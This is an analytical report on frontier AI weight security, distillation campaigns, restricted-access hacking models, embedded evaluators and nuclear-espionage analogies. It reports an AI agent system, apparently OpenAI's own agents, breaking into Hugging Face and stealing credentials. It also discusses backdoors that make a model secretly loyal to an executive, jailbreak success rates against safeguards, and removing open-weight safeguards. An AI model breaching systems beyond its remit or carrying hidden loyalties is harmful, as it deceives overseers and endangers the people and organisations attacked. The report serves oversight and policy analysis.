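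But complicated loyalties may leave more evidence. Lamerton and Roger needed about 60,000 training conversations to produce theirs, whereas a simple backdoor in the same kind of model worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. In a large company, other people might notice that much unusual data, unless AI systems had taken over their jobs.

Audits can also deter tampering even if they often miss it. An executive who faces a 30 per cent chance of exposure risks prison and the loss of his company, and he can't be sure which tests the auditors will use. Audits will deter him much less if the auditors can only ask the model questions, or if he can send them away.

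## The record of theft, copying and catching up

Weight security prolongs a developer's lead only if rivals have no easier way to get the same capabilities. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights, but there is a lot of evidence that rivals learn from frontier models' outputs and match those models within months.

### Known thefts

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although they noted reports of other breaches. More than 100 experts guided their *International AI Safety Report*, so it is unlikely to have missed a well-known case.

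No confirmed theft of a frontier model seems to have become public since then, but thieves have taken less advanced models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* covers a September 2026 report by Google's threat analysts, which says that between April and June extortion gangs stole models, prompts, source code and research from organisations in North America and Europe, and threatened to publish them unless the victims paid. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* reports that one victim, a healthcare organisation, lost one of its own models along with drug research. These thefts presumably included the models' weights, though a healthcare company's model is unlikely to help anyone take over a country.

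On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). He asked for details of every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights, and of their defences. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and none of them seems to have answered the letters in public. Their answers would be useful even if every attempt had failed, because they would show how often intruders try and how far they get.

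### Why the lack of a known case proves little

Extortion gangs have to tell their victims what they have stolen, and they often threaten to tell the public too. An intelligence agency has good reason to keep a theft secret, because a company that learns of it will fix the weakness the spies used. The lack of a known case is therefore stronger evidence that criminals haven't stolen model weights than that states haven't.

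If a state's theft of a frontier model is less likely to become public than a criminal's, the lack of any report is weaker evidence against it. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that criminals have stolen a frontier model, and the same chance that a state has. If a criminal theft would have an 80 per cent chance of becoming public by now, the lack of any report should cut the first figure to about 8 per cent. If a state theft would have only a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, the second figure should fall only to about 28 per cent. These numbers are invented, but RAND's experts also thought that such state operations rarely become public.

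Companies may also miss what is happening on their own systems. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face over a weekend and stole credentials, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. Hugging Face detected the attack but didn't know whose model was behind it. The attackers were probably OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI discovered this only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its August 2026 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. This wasn't a theft of weights, but if a leading developer needs a week to discover a noisy attack by its own agents, a careful spy could probably go unnoticed for much longer.

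### Distillation campaigns

The most detailed account of copying through outputs is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic says three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

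DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which produced worked examples for training another model. It also had Claude suggest inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks this was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's models to avoid censored topics. MiniMax concentrated on programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

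Data like this is cheap. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens. At RAND's 2024 figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, generating them would cost about $160,000, compared with the $78 million reported for training GPT-4. The copier still has to train a model, and Anthropic points out that both this training and large-scale distillation require advanced chips.

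In September the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name the same three companies, as well as Alibaba (which Anthropic had also accused by then), StepFun and Z.AI. They say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development, and say DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

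### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic almost certainly received millions of suspicious requests, but it is less clear who sent them and how much they helped the senders. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions. It matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's published plans. But its post doesn't include the records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips.

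The agencies present their claims as findings, but the dates in at least one of them can't be right. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. DeepSeek might have used GPT-5 for a later version. Anthropic's figures alone also don't show that distillation is the core of DeepSeek's work, because DeepSeek accounts for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic counted. But a small number of well-chosen examples can improve a model a lot, and DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies.

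China rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called an earlier White House memo on distillation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. After the September advisory, the embassy said the United States was deliberately attacking the progress of China's AI industry, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman credited that progress to self-reliance, as CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports. China's commerce ministry also said America had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* These statements deny the charge in general terms but don't address the account data. None of the three companies Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*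 appeared.

Some large-scale distillation very probably took place. How far behind these companies would be without it is unknown.

The campaigns are also weak evidence that Claude's weights had not been stolen. A company that already had them would have little need for thousands of fraudulent accounts, and MiniMax's rush to a newly released model suggests that it had no other access to that model. The evidence is weaker for the Chinese state, because an intelligence agency with stolen weights might keep them from private companies, whose commercial products could reveal the theft.

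### Why secure weights don't stop distillation

Distillers use the access that a company sells, so even perfect weight security wouldn't stop them. The agencies instead want companies to verify customers' identities more strictly and watch for accounts that are active around the clock. They also suggest giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers. Another option, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), is to switch them to a weaker model without telling them.

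This last measure could hinder oversight. An outside auditor testing through an ordinary account might also get the weaker model without knowing it, and a chief executive who wanted to hide a capability would have a respectable reason to build such a system.

The American government has other ways to respond, including the sanctions that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in September. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted in May that the government's plan would worry the Chinese companies much.

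The surest defence against distillation is to stop selling access to the model, since outsiders can't distil a model they can't query. Secure weights would then protect a much longer lead. A company close to automating AI research might stop selling access for purely commercial reasons, as in the SL5 standard's main example. Securing the weights and withholding the model from customers is therefore the combination that most favours exclusive access.

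### How far behind the followers are

Estimates of the lead that security protects vary widely. Gekker and colleagues write that a thief could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". Recent comparisons of finished models suggest a lead of months.

In the newest report, from November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China reject the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. They cite an open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI. In September an American developer reported that this model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which its maker had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, called Zhipu's model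 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far.

Five months is not very different from six, and the comparison covers only one kind of task. Zhipu had also matched a model from April, and America's best models had improved by September. The case is important because a capability too dangerous to sell in April was free to download in September. According to the committees' chairmen, anyone could remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

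Keeping Mythos Preview off the market didn't prevent this. The American agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.AI (Zhipu) had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If those models had some of the same skills as Mythos Preview, a rival could learn them without using it. Zhipu may also have developed many of those skills independently.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card, which describes its tests, in June 2026, and the agencies issued their advisory on 8 September. If the agencies are right, Moonshot used one of America's newest models to train a competing product within about three months. But Moonshot ranked K3 behind the best American models overall, so it hadn't fully caught up.

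A distilled model may also seem closer to the original in ability than it is. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A model trained on another model's answers to programming problems might do well on programming tests but much worse on unfamiliar work. Popular tests could therefore understate how far behind such models are.

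### Who benefits from a model that is a few months behind

An open model can be a useful check even if it isn't the best model available. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, it first sent its questions to a commercial frontier model, but the model's safeguards blocked them because it couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own servers. A legislature or newspaper investigating the owner of a closed model might need the same independence.

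Attackers benefit too. The House committees' chairmen describe break-ins at several South Korean banks in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China and a DeepSeek model.

These benefits to defenders also depend on whether Chinese companies continue to publish their weights. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, Chinese developers might stay a few months behind America's while courts, universities and smaller countries fell much further behind. The lag between the two states would then be a poor measure of how many people could check either of them.

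The longer a model's lead over open models, the more damage a theft of its weights could do, and the more power its holder has if it prevents one. If a comparable open model will appear in five months, a thief gets the capability five months early, and a holder who keeps the weights secure has exclusive access for about that long. The holder keeps its advantage in computing power however long the lead is.

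Comparing release dates also understates how long a company has exclusive access to a capability. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and rivals match it five months after release, the company has had the capability to itself for nine months.

### When the same lag means a bigger gap

Five or six months of exclusive access might be tolerable at one rate of progress and dangerous at another. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That is at least a threefold increase in a year. If growth is steady, half a year multiplies the length of task by the square root of the yearly figure:

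| Growth in task length per year | Leader's advantage over a rival six months behind |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times |

In the top row, when the follower can do half-hour tasks, the leader can do tasks that take about 52 minutes. In the bottom row, the leader can do tasks that take nearly 16 hours, which might include finding and exploiting a serious flaw in a military network. Task length is only a rough measure of capability, and progress may never be as fast as in the lower rows. But a developer that automates its own research might reach that speed while its rivals are still working at the old one, and its lead in months could grow as well. If it also stopped selling its best model, it would cut off distillation just as the gap was widening.

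A lag in months can't distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, somebody would have to compare the leader's best internal model with the best model outsiders can run, on the same day, and repeat the comparison every few months. If the gap in capability stays about the same or shrinks, exclusive access is likely to be brief and of limited use. If the gap widens while the lag stays at six months, progress is accelerating and secure weights are protecting something much more valuable. The tests should include hacking and AI research, and be new each time so that nobody can train for them. Only the developer can supply the internal model, so outside evaluators would need access to it before release.

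## Case studies of frontier models kept under restricted access

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each built a model whose hacking capabilities they considered too dangerous to sell to everyone. Each company chose a small group of organisations and gave them access to those capabilities.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, this general-purpose model is good at hacking because it is good with software in general. A model that understands a complex program well enough to change it can also find the program's flaws. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that by the time of the announcement the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The UK's AI Security Institute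 (AISI), a government body, tested the model and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks and exploit flaws it had discovered by itself.

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to let defenders use the model first. Its 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic kept the weights, but partners could use the model through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so some copies probably ran in other companies' data centres.

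In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet the company's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. The company consulted the American government and the security industry before expanding the programme, but it decided whom to admit.

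### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for models at this level, even during development. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal.

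OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests behind this decision. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. On an operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI planned to sell Astra widely but limit advanced hacking work to a small group of testers, and later to members of Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defenders. It also had a commercial reason to choose its testers carefully. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue.

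| | Mythos Preview | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the weights? | Anthropic, probably with copies in cloud companies' data centres | OpenAI |
| Who could use the full hacking capability? | Anthropic's staff and about 50 organisations, then about 200 | OpenAI's staff and a small group of testers, then Daybreak Blue |
| Who chose them? | Anthropic, after consulting the US government and others | OpenAI |
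| For how long? | From April 2026; its successors are still only for vetted organisations | From September 2026, with wider access planned |
| What could outsiders check? | AISI could test the model and partners could use it, but nobody published a count of repairs | At first, little beyond OpenAI's account of its own tests |

### Release policy or weight security?

These cases show that exclusive access to a strong capability has already occurred. The companies withheld the capability because they feared what customers would do with it. They could have done the same with badly protected weights, so weight security did not create the exclusive access. There are no reports that anyone used either model to seize power.

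Weight security helped keep access to Mythos restricted. Anthropic later released the public Fable models, with safeguards that block or limit dangerous work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Someone who stole Fable 5.2's weights and removed the safeguards would therefore have something close to Mythos 5.2.

Safeguards on a public model can also fail without a theft. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking work, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently has an 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who makes ten has a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI adds other filters and monitors accounts, so the real chance should be lower. But an outsider may still occasionally be able to use a capability that the company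 reserves for its partners.

By September at least two companies had models of this kind, so neither had a monopoly. On one of Anthropic's hacking tests, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 per cent. Each company's models were tested on different tasks, so the scores don't show how much the models' abilities differ.

### Does a model like Mythos make a coup easier?

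Mythos makes some coups more plausible because it reduces the number of people a plot needs. Breaking into many government systems at once used to take a large team of specialists, any of whom might refuse or expose the plot. A small group might manage it with a model that finds and exploits security flaws by itself. The group might only need to shut down communications or payments for a day during a disputed election, rather than take over an army's robots as in Forethought's hacking scenario.

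Glasswing reduces this danger by helping defenders repair their systems, but Anthropic alone decides which systems matter and whom to trust, with no law or agreed public standard to follow. A country outside the programme might have to ask an American company for help finding flaws in its own networks. Plotters would also have good reason to bribe, pressure or infiltrate the company that controls access.

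Releasing Mythos without restrictions might have been worse than limiting access. Anthropic's executives would still have had the model, and so would anyone outside the company who was plotting to seize power. The restriction mostly hurts people who want to use Mythos to test their own defences but can't get access. Anthropic also publicly described what Mythos could do, so legislators and rivals could prepare.

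### Did defenders use the time?

Anthropic's main argument for restricting Mythos was that defenders needed time before other companies had similar models. In the first eight weeks, Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing what the model finds. Many partners also use Mythos to write repairs, but Anthropic hasn't published how many of these they have completed.

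The 10,000 flaws average about 200 for each of the first 50 partners. In a hypothetical case, a partner that began repairs in April and fixed ten flaws a week would finish in late August, just before a freely available Chinese model reportedly matched Mythos Preview at building attack tools. At five a week, also a hypothetical rate, it would still be working in January 2027. The model presumably kept finding flaws after June as well. Because repairs could lag so far behind discovery, the number of flaws fixed would be a better measure of Glasswing's success than the number found.

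Repairs to widely used software also protect people outside the programme. A parliament that has never used Mythos benefits when it installs a repaired version of its web browser. But these repairs don't cover software that only the parliament uses, or an army's private networks. In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, Glasswing's 200 or so members made up about 0.1 per cent of it.

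Glasswing's partners have to protect their findings as well as their access to the model, because someone who stole a list of unrepaired flaws could attack the affected systems without having the model.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) had used Claude on classified networks for intelligence analysis and planning. During contract talks, it wanted permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic asked to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It said that such surveillance violates fundamental rights and that current models are too unreliable to run weapons alone. Both exclusions matter for concentrated power because a leader with automated surveillance and weapons depends on fewer people who might refuse an order.

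When the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. In March the department used two separate laws to formally declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged both decisions.

According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer argued that the department could no longer trust Anthropic and faced a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer replied that a customer who doesn't trust a supplier can simply stop buying from it.

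The courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the department could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticising it in public (Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026)). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other decision by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges accepted evidence that Claude had refused some questions from government researchers, and that Anthropic had said one possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The majority held that under this second law the department didn't have to show that Anthropic meant any harm.

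Part of the ruling concerned Anthropic's control over the model. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version for government customers, after delivery. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that reasoning, any developer that trains its own models might count as a risk to a government that wants complete control of them.

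Seventeen former national security officials asked the court in October to reconsider. They argued that the department had made its decision before finding reasons for it, and that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). By 20 November the court had not said whether it would rehear the case, though Morse (2026) expected that it would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

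### Can a firm refuse a state?

Anthropic refused and kept its restrictions. It says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A company with less money or fewer other customers might have given in.

The refusal did much less to limit the government, because it could use other suppliers. By 1 May, nine weeks after Trump's order, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. One firm's refusal is a strong check only if its rivals also refuse or have much weaker models. A monopolist could have resisted more effectively, but the public would have had to trust it to use that power well.

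The dispute also shows how hard it is to enforce terms of use once a customer depends on a model. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That doesn't mean the Pentagon broke the two restrictions. But if Anthropic really can't alter a delivered copy of ClaudeGov, it may not be able to stop a forbidden use. It would have to rely on the contract and the model's refusals.

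The government has a serious argument. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and battle management, and that the department's suppliers do this work. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country defends itself. That claim is weakest for surveillance of its own citizens, where a leader could use the same authority to stay in power.

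The US government easily stopped Anthropic from providing two of its models. On 12 June, it ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disagreed with the order but shut both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details, and that the company believed the reason was a minor way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

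The government lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. The government was now helping to decide who could use the model, although Anthropic had kept the weights throughout.

In a statement on 26 February, Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic remove Claude's safeguards. The government doesn't appear to have carried out the threat, so these events can't show whether a company could resist such an order. But they do suggest that a government can get most of what it wants by punishing one supplier and hiring others.

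### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI. Later that month the largest American AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that called for independent auditors.

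Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture for this work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

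On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had also begun to get access. Six METR employees will see nearly everything Anthropic's own risk assessment team sees, except for information about users, legal matters and the design of the models (Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*). Anthropic can ask METR to remove certain kinds of confidential information from its reports but can't block publication.

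OpenAI's programme began a month later and is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests. Assessors can get training data, source code and unfinished versions of models when their work needs them. This access should help, because audits have worked better with training data than with questions alone.

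The terms still give OpenAI a lot of control. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest others. OpenAI can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, and can limit the evidence that Apollo publishes (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain publicly what it couldn't check (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)), so readers can at least judge how much its conclusions cover.

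Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

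Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies. METR's right to publish partly addresses these objections, because people would notice if Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report.

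These programmes are also mostly poorly suited to catching a chief executive who misuses a model. Apollo is checking whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers' intentions, but a model that a chief executive had secretly made loyal to himself would be doing what he intended. METR's broader access to Anthropic might reveal that an executive was using Mythos without the usual records, but because that access excludes user information, METR could find it hard to check how Anthropic's partners use the model.

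Employees may be the most likely to notice a leader's misuse, so it matters whether they can speak to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators who can hear only from approved staff will probably miss a plot those staff don't know about.

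## Historical cases: nuclear espionage and control of nuclear weapons

By late 2026, AI companies had been restricting their most dangerous models for only a few months, too little time to show what happens after a theft or an abuse of control. The United States has guarded nuclear weapons since 1945, which provides a longer record. Spies copied the designs of its first bombs, and its engineers later built locks that stop almost everyone except the president from using the weapons.

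### What the Los Alamos spies gave away

In 1944, the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs came with the British delegation to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project designed the first atomic bombs. In January 1950, he confessed to passing top-secret information about the laboratory's weapon designs to the Soviet Union (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Theodore Hall, an American physicist who first contacted a Soviet agent at 19, passed on details of the plutonium bomb called Fat Man and of ways to purify plutonium, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Theodore Hall*. Fat Man worked by implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who wrote a book about Hall, believe he revealed this method before Fuchs did, The Spokesman-Review reports.

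The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said the next year that Fuchs had saved the Soviets between one and two years (Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*). The Federation of American Scientists, a research group founded by Manhattan Project scientists, cites estimates that the spies together saved about two years. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, attributes an estimate of one to two years to historians. If that range is right, the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb between August 1950 and August 1951 without espionage, and the spies shortened the American monopoly by a fifth to a third.

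Nobody can check these figures by comparing them with a Soviet bomb project that had no spies. Mark Kramer, a Cold War historian quoted in RallyPoint's *Historians Find Another Spy in the U.S. Atomic Bomb Project*, thinks espionage helped Soviet scientists much more than they admitted, because it saved them from following false leads. But espionage doesn't fully explain why the Soviet test surprised Americans. According to MiGFlug, the CIA had just given mid-1953 as the most probable date, nearly four years too late. Two years of help from spies would account for only about half of that error. The rest was bad forecasting, which can also make an AI developer think its lead is longer than it is.

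The public learned about Hall only in 1995, and about a fourth Los Alamos spy, the engineer Oscar Seborer, only in 2019 (The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019)). The FBI had questioned Hall in 1951, but the government could not use its best evidence in court without revealing that it could read Soviet cables (Gusterson, 2023). A victim may therefore have its own reasons to keep a theft secret, so the lack of a publicly known theft of frontier weights is even less reassuring.

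### Did ending the monopoly make the world safer?

Hall said he had worried about an American monopoly of atomic weapons if a depression followed the war (Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*). He later said he had feared that a fascist government might come to power in America and keep the monopoly. In a statement quoted in *Atomic spies*, he suggested that America might have dropped an atomic bomb on China in 1949 or the early 1950s if the Soviet Union had not had its own.

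The Federation of American Scientists points out that the West did not use its monopoly to expand or to attack the Soviet Union. That is some evidence against Hall, but America could not easily have dominated the world with its small early arsenal even if it had wanted to. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025) reports that the country had nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, and that its bomber force expected to need at least 40 days to get ready for war.

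The spies made the most difference in the year or two after August 1949. The Korean War began in June 1950, and in November President Truman said that the use of nuclear weapons there was under active consideration. Without the spies, he might have decided whether to use the bomb without having to worry about a Soviet one, which supports Hall's argument. But having the bomb may also have made Stalin more willing to back North Korea's invasion, in which case espionage helped cause the war. The evidence doesn't show which effect was larger.

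The Soviet bomb made power less concentrated among states, but not within them. It could deter an American government from attacking other countries, but it couldn't help Americans resist if their own government became the dictatorship Hall feared. It also gave a terrible weapon to Stalin, who was already a dictator.

After losing its nuclear monopoly, the United States raced to build a stronger weapon rather than settle for equality with the Soviet Union. Four days after Fuchs signed his confession, Truman told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. The confession was probably not the main reason, since the Soviet test had already started the debate over that weapon.

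### Who was kept in the dark

Stalin reportedly knew about the Manhattan Project long before Truman did (The Moscow Times). Nobody told Truman about it while he was vice-president, and he learned of it only when he became president in April 1945. Knight-Boyle shows how much this limited his role. In the first memo Truman read on the bomb, the project's director, General Leslie Groves, assumed that America would use it against Japan. The secretary of war and the army's chief of staff authorized the order to bomb Hiroshima. Groves later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference".

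Secrecy failed to stop Soviet intelligence, but it kept an elected official from questioning the plans until they were almost complete. The managers of a secret AI project could likewise lose the model to a foreign state and still keep legislators uninformed.

### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working in the Netherlands in 1972 on technology for URENCO, a Dutch, British and German uranium enrichment project. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas very fast to separate out the rare form of uranium that can fuel a bomb. According to *Part 1* (2021), an online history of the affair, the United States had insisted in the 1960s that the Dutch classify this technology, partly to keep it from foreigners. Khan returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with stolen designs and founded a laboratory the next year (Nuclear Museum). Pakistan tested its first nuclear device in May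 1998.

Khan had built a secret network to import parts for the laboratory, and he then used it to export them (RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*). In 1987 Iran paid around $3 million for a set of designs, but it struggled to build centrifuges from them. From 1993 it bought machines and parts, which became the basis of its enrichment programme at Natanz (openDemocracy). North Korea received nuclear technology in exchange for missile technology, and Libya received designs and components for centrifuges and warheads (Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*). In October 2003 Western governments intercepted thousands of parts on their way to Libya, and Khan confessed in 2004. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer 2005) states that the full extent of the transfers is unknown.

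So one theft helped at least four governments. URENCO had no control over its designs once they reached Pakistan, and the man who stole them also sold them on. If a state stole a model's weights, their further spread would similarly depend on that state's security and the honesty of its staff. A poorly protected AI company might lose its model to a government that could keep it secret, and a dishonest official there might then pass it to others.

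Iran's difficulties show why the designs were not enough. A centrifuge's rotor has to stay intact at more than 100,000 revolutions a minute, which The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes as at the limits of modern engineering. Buyers also needed parts, which inspectors could seize at a border. Export controls on chips could similarly restrict access to hardware after a theft of weights, but Khan's network sold to other countries for about 16 years before the seizure. A buyer of stolen weights might also be able to rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips.

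### Locks and the two-person rule

By the early 1960s the United States had placed many nuclear weapons in Europe, and officials worried that an ally might seize one or that a disturbed person might fire one. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons assigned to NATO, including those held by American forces (The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962)). These locks, called permissive action links, prevent a weapon from working until it receives a numerical code.

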